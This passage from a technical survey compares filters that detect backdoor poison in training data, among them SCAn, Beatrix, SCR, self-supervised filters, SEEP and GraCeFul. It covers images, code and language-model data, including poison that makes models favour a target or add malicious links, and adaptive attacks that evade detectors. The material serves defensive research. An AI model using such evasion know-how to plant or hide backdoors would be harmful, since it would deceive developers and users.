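It is less clear why the attacks failed when the filter left most of the poison in place. For the two collision attacks, the filter may have removed the images nearest to the chosen test image, which probably do the most harm. The failure of gradient matching is harder to explain. Removing about 200 of 50,000 images should not lower accuracy by five percentage points, and accuracy fell by a similar amount with every other defence in the comparison. Some other difference in how the researchers trained the defended networks may have weakened the attack, so the low success rates are not good evidence that the filter works.

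Deep k-NN was, however, more likely to remove gradient-matched poison than clean examples. The poison made up 1% of the data but between 9% and 23% of what deep k-NN removed. EPIC, a defence that drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, did worse than chance, discarding about 40% of the data but only 12% of the gradient-matched poison.

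## Comparing a class with other classes, trusted samples or label-free embeddings

A defender can use information from outside the suspect class to estimate what clean data look like. SCAn uses the other classes to estimate how much clean examples normally vary. Beatrix and SCR compare each example with trusted ones. Other methods replace the poisoned network's embeddings with those of an encoder trained without labels.

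### SCAn: variation shared between classes

Tang and colleagues designed SCAn to detect source-specific backdoors, whose triggers work only on images from chosen classes. They write the embedding of an example with label $t$ as

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the identity of the class and $\varepsilon$ is the example's variation. In face recognition, the identity is the person and the variation is the pose or expression. SCAn assumes that $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with the same covariance $S_\varepsilon$ in every class. A defender can then estimate $S_\varepsilon$ from trusted images of all the classes together, without relying on the suspect class. A poisoned class should have two identities, $\mu_1$ for the clean examples and $\mu_2$ for the poison, with the same kind of variation around each.

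The method has four steps:

1. Compute embeddings for the trusted images and the training set.
2. Estimate $S_\varepsilon$ from the trusted images using expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden parts of each embedding and the covariances.
3. Split each class into two groups, starting at random. Estimate the two identities, move each example to the group that fits it better given $S_\varepsilon$, and repeat until the groups stop changing.
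4. Test whether two groups describe the class much better than one.

The test is a likelihood-ratio test. Its statistic is twice the logarithm of how much more probable the embeddings are under two groups than under one:

$$J_t = \sum_{r}\left[(r-\mu_t)^{\mathsf T}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^{\mathsf T}S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\right],$$

where $j$ is the group that $r$ belongs to. SCAn then measures how far $J_t$ lies from the median over all the classes,

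$$J_t^* = \frac{|J_t - \mathrm{median}(J)|}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}(J)},$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their own median. It flags the class if $J_t^*$ exceeds $e^2$, about 7.4. (The published version first standardises $J_t$ using a chi-squared distribution, but this shifts and scales every class's value equally, so it cancels out.)

If the split matches the poison exactly, the same algebra as for the variance of a class gives $J_t = n\,e(1-e)\rho^2$, where $n$ is the size of the class, $e$ is the fraction that is poisoned and $\rho$ is the gap between the clean and poisoned means after whitening with $S_\varepsilon$. In the earlier worked example, a class of 5,000 signs with 5% poison would have a $J_t$ of about 34,000, compared with about 3,200 for a clean class of the same size cut in half.

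SCAn is therefore close to running 2-means on whitened data. Large natural differences are less likely to determine the split than in activation clustering, but SCAn can still miss a small group of poisoned examples. $J_t$ also grows with the size of the class, so a small poisoned class may score lower than a large clean one.

### How well SCAn detects source-specific backdoors

SCAn still outperformed activation clustering at stricter settings than those in the earlier traffic-sign test. When set to catch 99.5% of the target classes, SCAn flagged 0.19% of clean traffic-sign classes and no clean CIFAR-10 classes, while activation clustering flagged 90.6% and 47.8%, respectively. Tang and colleagues also tried four triggers on each of three data sets (traffic signs, ImageNet photographs and faces), and the target class scored orders of magnitude higher than the clean classes.

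SCAn's assumption that images vary in much the same ways within every class is plausible for faces and traffic signs. It seems less plausible for CIFAR-10, since dogs, unlike planes, can change posture, but SCAn worked on that dataset too.

SCAn also assumes that most classes are clean, because it compares each class with the median. With 1% of the training set as trusted data, it began to miss target classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target. With 18%, it could handle attacks on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes. An attacker who targets more than half of the classes can defeat the comparison, but on ImageNet such an attack lowered the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and succeeded only 58.4% of the time, compared with 99.3% for an attack on a single class.

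Tang and colleagues argue that an attacker could not easily tailor poison to SCAn, because the attacker would need to know $S_\varepsilon$. When they trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the differences between the networks' covariance matrices were about as large as the matrices themselves. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks can encode the same information in a different order or orientation, which changes $S_\varepsilon$ but leaves $J_t$ the same. They also spent a month adjusting a trigger over 10,000 rounds without meaningfully lowering the target class's score. Qi and colleagues later evaded SCAn completely on CIFAR-10 with adaptive attacks that did not require knowing $S_\varepsilon$.

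### Beatrix: how activations occur together

SCAn relies on a difference between the means of the clean and poisoned groups. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that this is not enough when every poisoned image has its own trigger, because the two means are then closer together. SCAn also assumes that features are normally distributed, but in the paper's test of a network trained on such images, about 60% of the features were not.

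Their method, Beatrix, looks at which activations tend to occur together. A layer of an image network outputs $n$ channels, each of which records how strongly some feature is present at each of $m$ positions. If $v$ is the $n \times m$ matrix of these activations, the Gram matrix of order $p$ is

$$G^p = \left(v^p (v^p)^{\mathsf T}\right)^{1/p},$$

with the powers applied to each entry separately. Each entry of $G^1$ records how strongly two channels respond at the same positions. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations. The reason for using products is that, for a random vector $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, the average of $xx^{\mathsf T}$ is $\mu\mu^{\mathsf T} + S$. Two groups with the same mean can therefore still differ in their Gram matrices.

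Beatrix computes these matrices for about 30 trusted images of each class. For every entry, it calculates the median and the median absolute deviation, and treats values within ten deviations of the median as normal. It scores an example by the relative amount its entries fall outside those ranges, on average. The defender sets the cut-off from the scores of held-out trusted images, for instance so that 95% of them pass. Treating each entry separately avoids estimating a huge covariance matrix from 30 images.

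Beatrix finds the target class by comparing the examples it classifies as normal with those it flags as suspicious, using a test that does not assume the data are normally distributed. The table shows F1 scores for finding target classes, as percentages.

| | Traffic signs, one trigger | Traffic signs, a trigger per image | CIFAR-10, one trigger | CIFAR-10, a trigger per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
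| Activation clustering | 92.5 | 11.1 | 79.1 | 42.1 |
| SCAn | 96.2 | 36.9 | 91.4 | 47.1 |
| Beatrix | 96.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 90.9 |

The three methods perform similarly when all the poison shares a trigger, and only Beatrix still works well when the triggers differ. But the attack in this test trains a trigger generator together with the classifier, which someone who only supplies data cannot do.

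Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and penalises differences between the Gram matrices of poisoned and clean images. With a heavy penalty on CIFAR-10, Beatrix caught only 14% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%, but the network's accuracy fell to 69.5%, which its owner would notice. The researchers emphasise this loss of accuracy. A lighter penalty was more worrying because it cut Beatrix's detection rate to 51.7% while the attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time and accuracy was 89.8%, about four points below that of the same backdoored network without the penalty.

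### SCR: rebuilding an example from trusted ones

Beatrix checks every example in a class against the same ranges, while SCR builds a separate comparison for each example. A speed-limit sign photographed at dusk may look unusual compared with the average sign but ordinary compared with other signs photographed at dusk.

Suppose that $h_i$ is the embedding of a suspect example and $h^r_1, h^r_2, \ldots$ are those of the trusted examples with the same label. Yang and colleagues find the weights $\alpha_j$ that minimise

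$$\Big\|h_i - \sum_j \alpha_j h^r_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j \alpha_j^2, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1.$$

The reconstruction is a weighted average of trusted embeddings that is as close to $h_i$ as possible, with a small penalty for relying on only a few of them. The constraints keep this average inside the region that the trusted examples span, so it can't match an embedding that the trigger has moved out of that region. The residual $r_i$ is the difference between the embedding and its reconstruction, and it should contain most of the trigger's effect but little ordinary variation.

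A large residual can also mean that no trusted example resembles the image. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. It models each class's residuals as a mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift $u_c$, and fits the model by expectation-maximisation. The strength of the shift is $U_c = |u_c|/\sqrt{d}$ for residuals of $d$ numbers. SCR flags a class if

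$$\frac{U_c - \mathrm{median}(U)}{\mathrm{MAD}(U)} > 10.$$

In a flagged class, each example's score is the length of its residual along the direction of $u_c$. To set the threshold, SCR rebuilds every trusted example from the other trusted examples in its class and scores it in the same way. If the $m$ resulting scores have mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the threshold is

$$\bar s + t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{m}},$$

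where $t$ is the 99th percentile of Student's t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With 30 trusted examples, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. It does not require the defender to guess how much poison there is.

Yang and colleagues replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Using the class mean instead of a separate reconstruction for each example reduced average detection from 99.7% to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.8% to 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Using the single nearest trusted example reduced detection to 18% on CIFAR-10 and to zero on the other two data sets. Scoring by the size of the residual instead of its length along the shared shift reduced detection to between 16% and 70%.

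### Clean images lost from the target class

SCR needs to screen the classes first. Without this step, it flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images, although the threshold is meant to let 99% of them pass. The researchers explain that SCR fits the shift to the suspect examples, so in a clean class the shift reflects whatever accidental pattern those examples contain. The trusted examples were not part of the fit, so they score lower along that direction.

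The same problem probably affects the classes that SCR does flag. Its average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is 1.96%, and all the false positives come from flagged classes. If SCR flags only the target class, it deletes about a fifth of that class's clean images. By the same calculation, its rates of 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet mean that it deletes more than 40% of the target class's clean images.

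After retraining on the SCR-filtered data, accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than for a network trained with exactly the poison removed. Some of this gap may be chance, because networks trained on the original clean data did slightly worse than those trained on the SCR-filtered data on two of the three data sets. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and average attack success fell below 1% on all three. When the data contained no poison, SCR flagged no classes and deleted nothing.

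### SCR and eight rival detectors

Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other detectors, using 30 trusted images per class for every method that needed them. They ran twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other two data sets, where three of the clean-label attacks had succeeded too rarely to include. The table shows the average percentage of poison caught before the slash and the average percentage of clean images flagged after it.

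| Detector | What it looks for | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | A shift shared by residuals | 99.7 / 2.0 | 99.9 / 0.4 | 99.8 / 0.2 |
| SPECTRE | Extra variance after whitening | 86.0 / 3.1 | 65.6 / 0.6 | 66.1 / 0.3 |
| SAM-Beatrix | Beatrix's signal in a network trained to strengthen it | 83.2 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 5.1 | 77.8 / 5.0 |
| Beatrix | Unusual Gram matrices | 81.2 / 3.9 | 37.4 / 3.7 | 53.7 / 10.6 |
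| Confusion Training | Examples still learned when mislabelled clean data disrupt training | 80.3 / 2.8 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 87.0 / 1.2 |
| PSBD | Predictions that shift when parts of the network are switched off | 74.1 / 19.9 | 54.8 / 2.5 | 53.0 / 4.1 |
| AGPD | Unusual gradients of activations | 71.2 / 4.1 | 43.3 / 0.2 | 63.9 / 15.8 |
| FLARE | Clusters across many layers | 41.3 / 10.3 | 52.7 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 0.3 |
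| SCAn | Two groups instead of one | 40.0 / 0 | 65.9 / 0 | 65.7 / 0 |

SCR caught at least 98% of the poison in all 30 tests. Every rival method caught less than 80% in at least one test on each data set.

Results varied widely around the averages. SCAn found the right class in only 17 of the 30 tests, but whenever it did, it caught at least 90% of the poison and flagged almost no clean images. Confusion Training often caught all the poison but sometimes caught none. Beatrix was designed to detect attacks that give each image its own trigger, but against such an attack it caught only 6% of the poison on CIFAR-100, compared with 88% on CIFAR-10.

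SCAn also missed all three source-specific attacks, which it was designed to detect. On CIFAR-10, the attack used 1,000 poisoned images and 1,500 cover samples, the same numbers as the attack that SCAn had detected almost perfectly in its original tests. The new tests used a larger network and 300 trusted images instead of 1,000. Either change could explain the miss, since a larger network can have longer embeddings, and SCAn needs more images to estimate $S_\varepsilon$ when embeddings are longer.

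When Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images as inputs, it caught 83% of the poisoned images in the adaptive blended attack on CIFAR-10. It caught 7% in the tests by Qi and colleagues, where it had to identify the target class itself. Yang and colleagues also used more poisoned images, 500 instead of 150, but the difference in detection rates supports the suspicion that SPECTRE had been filtering the wrong class in the tests by Qi and colleagues.

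Every attack in the comparison has a single target class, which suits SCR because it looks for classes that stand out from the rest. Several target classes would raise the median and could hide one another, a case Yang and colleagues leave to future work. SCR's other main assumption is that the poisoned images share a shift, which an attacker could try to weaken by varying the trigger's effect. The adaptive blended attack already varies its trigger, and SCR caught at least 98.6% of its poison on every data set. The researchers also ran an attack designed against SCR, but these averages exclude it.

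### When trusted samples are few or poisoned

Thirty trusted images per class is a modest requirement for CIFAR-10, where it means 300 images, but for Tiny ImageNet it means 6,000, equal to 6% of the training set's size. SCR's detection rate stopped improving at around 30 images per class and was lower with very few. One reason is that the threshold rises from 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to about 8 if a class has only three trusted images. Very few images also cannot represent all the ordinary variation in a class.

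SCAn and Beatrix seem to need less trusted data. SCAn could still identify the target class when trusted data was 0.3% of the data set, and Beatrix could with eight images per class. These tests measured whether the methods found the right class, which is easier than catching nearly every poisoned example in it.

A trusted set that contains poison could be a more serious problem, because the defender may not know about it. Ma and colleagues point out that even manual inspection can miss an invisible trigger. Their method still worked with up to five poisoned images among the 30 trusted images for each class, probably because it relies on medians, which a few unusual values barely change. SCAn tolerated up to 17% poison in its trusted data.

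Other defences are much more fragile. Han and colleagues report that an earlier study tested five representative defences and found that their performance collapsed even when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. SCR may also be sensitive to poison in the trusted set. If one of the trusted speed-limit signs is really a stickered stop sign, SCR can use it to rebuild the other stickered stop signs, which removes the trigger's effect from their residuals.

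*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) considers how to extract a trusted set from the suspect data. This is easier than filtering the whole data set because a clean subset smaller than 1% of the data can be enough for an effective defence, so the defender can discard anything doubtful. But almost everything kept has to be clean, and simple methods do not achieve this. Han and colleagues report that none of the five criteria tested in the study for choosing clean images from CIFAR-10 was precise enough, and that several did worse than random selection against at least one attack.

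Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, learns from a small set of examples that someone has verified and marked as either clean or poisoned, so the set doesn't have to be all clean. The method suits a defender who has already found some of the poison.

### Why an encoder trained without labels helps

A label-free encoder can remove the need for trusted examples. In SimCLR, a common training method, the network trains on two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each picture. It learns to give the two versions similar embeddings and different pictures dissimilar ones. Training uses no labels, so it doesn't connect a sticker with speed limits. A stop sign with a sticker should stay close to other stop signs, as long as the sticker changes the picture only slightly.

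Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, compared the embeddings of each CIFAR-10 image with and without a small patch. The patch had little effect on the embeddings, and the poisoned images remained much more similar to their source classes than to the target class. Attacks that change images more strongly, such as clean-label attacks that make the contents hard to recognise, moved the poisoned images away from all the clean ones.

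### A density model for each class

Sabolić and colleagues use these two patterns to build a filter. They train SimCLR on the suspect images without labels, then fit a separate normalising flow to the embeddings that carry each label. Each flow learns a reversible transformation from its class's embeddings to a standard normal distribution, which gives the probability density $p_y(z)$ of any embedding $z$ under class $y$.

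The method then identifies the target class. If a class contains stickered stop signs, its model has learned from images that belong to another class, so it gives unusually high densities to examples with other labels. For poison that lies away from all the clean data, the method looks for a class in which at least 5% of the examples have very low densities under every other class's model.

In the target class, each example's score is

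$$s_y(z) = \frac{p_y(z)}{\max_{y'\ne y}p_{y'}(z)}.$$

A stickered stop sign labelled as a speed limit scores low, because the stop-sign model gives it a high density. Poison that resembles no clean class scores high, because only the model trained on it gives it much density. The method therefore has to determine which pattern is present before deleting either end of the ranking.

By default, the method treats the most suspicious 15% of the target class as poison, keeps the least suspicious 30%, and discards the rest. It then trains a classifier on the images it kept and those from the other classes. Finally, it relabels each image in the suspicious 15% as the other class whose model fits it best and fine-tunes the classifier on the relabeled images.

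This last step turned out to be crucial. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with and without it.

| | Patch (BadNets) | Blended image | Warped image (WaNet) | Adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 81.0% |
| Filtering only | 95.9% | 51.0% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Relabelling only | 1.5% | 1.3% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Both | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Filtering alone left enough poison for the patch attack to work almost every time. Relabelling teaches the network that the trigger does not indicate the target class, even if the new labels are wrong. For the adaptive patches, only 42% of the new labels were correct, but none was the target label. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) also combined SimCLR embeddings with filtering and relabelling. In that study, attacks still succeeded 68.9% of the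 time with filtering alone and 79.8% with relabelling alone. Relabelling may have worked better for Sabolić and colleagues because they fine-tuned only on relabelled images, after the main training.

The method can work even when most of the target class is poisoned, because it compares each example with other classes instead of the class's own centre. When Sabolić and colleagues poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10, roughly two thirds of the target class was poison, but the attacks succeeded at most 1.9% of the time after the defence. The method keeps 30% of the class, so if more than 70% were poison, some of it would remain.

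Small amounts of poison are a greater weakness. With 0.1% of the data set poisoned, or about 50 images, the method failed to identify the target class, and the patch attack succeeded 99% of the time. Correctly labelled images with a faint trigger could go undetected too, because they don't resemble another class or lie apart from the clean data. The method also assumes there is only one target class.

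Sabolić and colleagues also tested an attacker who designs a trigger to move the embeddings of poisoned images towards the target class in a similar label-free encoder. The attack succeeded every time without a defence and 0.27% of the time with theirs. The filter treated the poison as separate from all the clean data. The researchers suggest that a trigger strong enough to move an image that far also makes the poisoned images resemble one another.

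### Clustering first and checking labels afterwards

The speech-command filter by Thebaud and colleagues reverses the usual order by clustering the recordings before it uses their labels. It trains an encoder on the recordings without labels and sorts all the embeddings into 1,000 clusters using k-means. In each cluster, it keeps the recordings with the most common label and removes the others. It then uses the remaining recordings to find directions that separate the labels well, projects the full data set onto those directions, and clusters and filters once more.

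The encoder is trained with DINO, a method in which one network receives a recording with added noise or echo and learns to match a second network's output for a different version of that recording.

This order helps when poison outnumbers the clean recordings in its class, as it did in the class labelled "left". The poisoned recordings made up only a tenth of the miscellaneous words they came from. When the filter clustered the recordings by sound, each poisoned one was grouped mostly with clean recordings labelled as miscellaneous, so its "left" label was in the minority. The filter caught 99.7% of the poison and removed 5.5% of the clean recordings, while activation clustering caught 4% of the poison in the same test.

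The method fails if the trigger determines the clusters. The clap in the main experiment played at 10% of its original volume. At 50%, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poison, about one recording, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The encoder had probably grouped the recordings by the clap instead of the word. Every recording in such a cluster would be labelled "left", so "left" would be the majority label and the filter would keep the poison. Deep k-NN has a similar weakness, since a poisoned sample's nearest neighbours can also be poisoned and have the same label.

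Thebaud and colleagues also tried deleting recordings only from the class that lost the most. This reduced the loss of clean recordings from 5.5% to 0.3%. But when the poison came from the much smaller class "no", the filter cleaned the wrong class, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. Filtering every class had reduced the success rate to 0.25%.

### Poisoned encoders

An encoder trained without labels can still be poisoned. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) addresses attacks that use unlabelled images to plant a backdoor in the encoder. Its defence finds possible triggers, pastes them onto other images to train a detector, removes every image the detector flags, and then retrains the encoder.

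Defenders can save time by downloading an encoder. Sabolić and colleagues got similar results with CLIP, a public encoder trained on images and captions, but they warn that attackers can plant backdoors in public encoders too. In the BadEncoder attack, the attacker alters a public encoder so that any image with the trigger has an embedding like those of the target class. A filter that measured only distances between embeddings could easily mistake the poison for clean data. Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on two encoders altered in this way, one of them CLIP. Using clean reference images, Beatrix detected at least 99.8% of the triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%.

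## Text, code and language-model data without fixed classes

Researchers developed most label-conditioned filters on images, where every example has one of a fixed set of labels. Some text data sets also have fixed labels. SST-2, a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, labels each sentence positive or negative, so a defender can group the sentences by class as they would images. Language models mostly learn from data without class labels, such as a prompt with a written response, a function with a description, or a passage of text.

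### Text that still has labels

CUBE, a text filter from 2022, looks for poison in a language model's embeddings. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) describes it as clustering all the training data and then removing the outliers. This differs from sorting by label first. But if the model has learned the labels, its embeddings should already separate positive from negative sentences, so the clusters will probably reflect the labels to some extent.

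*Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) tested CUBE on SST-2 with 0.3% of the sentences poisoned and mislabelled. CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by only two to six percentage points, in one case from 93.5% to 91.1%. Sorting by label would do little to concentrate such poison, because SST-2 has two classes of roughly similar size and 0.3% of the data set is therefore only about 0.6% of the target class.

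Even when poison is separate from the clean data, a defender may not be able to tell which group of outliers is the poison. In *SEEP*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) poisoned SST-2, trained BERT (a small language model from 2018) on it, and plotted the embeddings. The plot showed two separate groups of outliers, and it was hard to tell from the embeddings alone which one was poison.

Their method gets the missing information from the way the model learns. A backdoor is easy to learn, so the model becomes extremely confident about the labels of poisoned sentences. If $p_e(y_i|x_i)$ is the probability that the model gives to the label of sentence $i$ after training pass $e$, the score over $E$ passes is

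$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{1-p_e(y_i|x_i)}.$$

The fraction is 10 when the probability is 90% and 1,000 when it is 99.9%, so near-certain predictions raise the score most. For example, a sentence with probabilities of 50%, 99% and 99.9% over three passes scores 367. A sentence with probabilities of 90%, 95% and 98% scores 27, although its average probability is higher.

The 1% of sentences with the highest scores become the seeds. SEEP adds the five nearest neighbours of each seed, then the neighbours of those, and so on. It fits a smooth density to the seeds and stops when the average density at the newly added sentences is very low. He et al. needed both steps because confidence alone identified only some of the poison. They report that attacks succeeded much less often than with several earlier defences.

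SEEP searches the whole data set instead of sorting the sentences by label, and it uses each label only to measure the model's confidence. It also does not assume that the poison is the smaller group, and in the main experiments 20% of the data was poison. But it always chooses seeds, so it would remove at least 670 of SST-2's 67,349 training sentences even if the whole set were clean. If the model is most confident about an easy group of clean sentences, the search will start from those instead of from the poison.

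### What is lost without a class label

In a classification data set, the defender can check each label against the content, as with the stop signs labelled as speed limits. When the output is free text, the response takes the place of the label, but almost every response is different, so grouping examples by exact response would leave most of them in groups of one.

A defender could instead cluster the embeddings and filter each cluster. This might provide two of the benefits of sorting by label. Clustering would separate very different kinds of clean data, such as recipes and Python programs, and any poison that fell into a single cluster would make up a larger share of that cluster than of the whole dataset.

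Clustering would not provide the independent check that labels do, however, because clusters are computed from the embeddings and mostly can't disagree with them. If the poisoned examples lie close together, they may form their own cluster, in which each of them looks normal. If they lie among clean examples, their embeddings already resemble the rest of the cluster, so checking the same embeddings again is unlikely to identify them.

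In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, Yue, Liang and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in image encoders trained by self-supervised learning, which uses data without labels. They considered activation clustering unsuitable there because it works only on examples that carry the target label. The same objection applies to language models, which also begin by training on unlabelled text.

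The objection applies to the sorting step, since clustering needs no labels. The speech-command filter described earlier clusters recordings without labels but needs them to decide which recordings to remove. Filtering can also fail when labels are available. When Yue and colleagues ran activation clustering on a labelled version of their attack, it flagged every clean image in the target class but only 43% of the poison.

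### Possible substitutes for a class label

A good substitute for class labels would come from one part of an example, such as the prompt, so that the defender could check the other part against it. It would also have to separate the main kinds of data and concentrate the poison in a few groups, with clean examples still the majority in each group.

A defender could group the data by task type instead of by class, separating translations, summaries and factual questions, and look for responses that do not fit the task. For example, a web link may stand out among translations even if it does not in the whole data set. As with class labels, this would work less well against an attacker who spreads the poison evenly across the groups.

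Grouping examples by topic would suit a defense against an attack on one subject, such as an attempt to make a model praise a certain company. But if the attacker wrote most of the examples that mention the company, the clean ones would be the outliers in that group, and the filter could remove them instead of the poison.

The kind of response is probably the closest equivalent to a target class, because backdoor poison examples usually share the behaviour the attacker wants. A defender could collect all the refusals, or all the product recommendations, and examine their prompts. But they would have to think of the right kind of response in advance. Another model would probably have to sort the responses into groups, and its mistakes would create outliers too.

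Finer groups also leave fewer examples for each estimate. Sorting 50,000 examples by twenty tasks and fifty topics gives an average of 50 per group. With embeddings of 768 numbers, a common length, poison in a group of that size would have to add about four times the ordinary variance to show up above the noise threshold given earlier.

Filters that sort the data first remain largely untested on code and free text. Researchers who have tried filters on such data describe running them on the whole data set at once, so their failures are not evidence against sorting first.

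### Filters on code models

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* used 300,000 Python functions for two tasks, summarizing a function and predicting its name. In the main tests, 5% of the functions contained a trigger, and all the poisoned functions in a task had the same output. The researchers ran spectral signatures on all the functions together and deleted as many functions as they had poisoned. The table shows the share of the poison the filter caught, averaged over versions of the filter that used one, two or three directions.

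| Trigger | Summaries | Function names |
|---|---|---|
| The same unused code in every function | 94.7% | 89.3% |
| Unused code that varies | 95.0% | 74.5% |
| Variable names altered differently in each function | 1.4% | 29.8% |

Sorting was unnecessary for the first two triggers, at least at this amount of poison. With 0.5% poison, the filter caught none of the functions with varying unused code on either task. The altered variable names were hard to find even at 5%. Deleting examples at random would have caught 5% of the poison, so the filter did worse than chance on the summaries, as it had against some of the image attacks.

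The researchers also ran activation clustering on the unsorted functions. With 5% poison in the summary task, the smaller cluster held 42% to 48% of all functions. It contained no poison for one trigger, while for the other two it contained nearly all the poison, along with seven to ten times as much clean code. So the poison mostly stayed together, but 2-means split the clean code roughly in half, as it tends to when one group is small.

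A defender who looked only at the outputs and counted repeated summaries would have found this attack without embeddings, because the attacker's summary appeared about 15,000 times. An attacker could avoid detection this way by varying the wording, and the defender would then have to group summaries by meaning.

### Filters that worked on free text

Clustering can remove poison even when the data has no classes. In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested CUBE, a clustering defence, on trivia questions with free-text answers, using the language model Llama-2-7B. They poisoned 10% of the data with responses that gave the normal answer followed by a sentence containing a malicious link. Three attacks succeeded between 95% and 99% of the time without a defence, and never after CUBE.

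Accuracy on clean questions fell by three to four percentage points, probably because the filter removed clean examples too. Both the clean and the poisoned examples had split into two distant clusters in the embeddings, which made them hard to tell apart precisely.

Wu and colleagues therefore clustered gradients instead of embeddings. The last layer of a language model is a matrix $W$ that turns the model's internal state $h_t$ at position $t$ into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For one training example, the gradient of the error with respect to $W$ is

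$$\sum_t (p_t - o_t)\,h_t^{\mathsf T},$$

where $p_t$ holds the model's predicted probabilities and $o_t$ is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all the others. The gradient therefore reflects the prompt, through $h_t$, and also the particular response that the example teaches, through $o_t$.

The GraCeFul filter applies a cosine transform to each gradient, keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result and reduces it to 32 numbers. It then splits the examples into two clusters and deletes the smaller one. On four question-answering data sets, GraCeFul found nearly all the poison with few false alarms, and average attack success fell to zero.

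The attacks in these tests suited the method because every poisoned response ended with the same sentence, so all the poisoned examples pushed $W$ in a similar direction. Poison whose responses share no wording could be much harder to separate. GraCeFul also relies on the poison being a minority of the whole data set, and because it always splits the data into two clusters, it would delete part of a clean data set.

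### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poison without an obvious shared feature. A language model instructed to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, wrote short responses to 52,000 general prompts. The researchers then removed every response in which they could detect a reference to the target. Models trained on the remaining responses still named the target as their favourite country or president 51% of the time on average over 32 training runs, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data.

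The researchers embedded each prompt together with its response, using a public sentence encoder, and tried four filters on the embeddings. One filter, isolation forest, flags examples that a few random splits of the data separate from the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the filtered data.

| Target | No filter | Random deletion of 10% | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest |
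|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% |
| Reagan | 76% | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% |
| Stalin | 65% | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% |
| UK | 46% | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% |

Each figure comes from about 50 questions, so differences of ten points or so could be chance. None of the filters stopped the attack.

This is weak evidence about filtering, though, partly because Draganov and colleagues do not describe any sorting. Also, except where they state otherwise, every example in their data sets was poison. A filter that looks for an unusual minority therefore had no clean majority to compare it with, and everything it kept was poison. The test shows that the attack survives the loss of some examples, but not whether the filters could find such poison in mostly clean data.

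Even a language model given a full description of the attack method and its target flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. After this filtering, the attack succeeded 48% of the time on average across four student models, compared with 56% after random deletion. Having another model paraphrase every response reduced the success rate to 36%. The informed model had caught all the poison in several other data sets, so it was not simply a poor detector.

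A classifier trained on known poison for the same four targets did find a weak signal, distinguishing clean responses and the four kinds of poison with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Deleting the examples it flagged stopped the Stalin attack, which the classifier recognised best, but the other three attacks still succeeded between 34% and 56% of the time.

Grouping responses by contributor might make better use of such a signal. If a score differed by an average of 0.2 standard deviations between poisoned and clean responses, it would be almost useless for judging a single response, but the averages of 1,000 responses from a malicious contributor and 1,000 from an honest one would differ by about 4.5 standard errors. The defender would need to find a suitable score and compare responses to similar prompts. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came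 from with checks on whole data sets and audits of the trained model.

Two of their other findings could help a defender. The attack's strength depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, not the number. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so adding enough trusted data should weaken the attack. The attack also worked better with more open-ended prompts. Training on 5,000 poisoned responses to very open-ended prompts made the model name the target more than half of the time, while the same number of responses to moderately open-ended prompts did so less than 20% of the time. It could therefore be useful to group this kind of data by how open-ended the prompts are.

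### Poison that looks like an ordinary task

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) presented an attack that makes a model more likely to reveal questions that other people contributed to its training data. To test whether the poison could be detected, they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics data set, then ran three text anomaly detectors on the prompts, the responses and the two together. They also asked a language model to judge the quality of each example.

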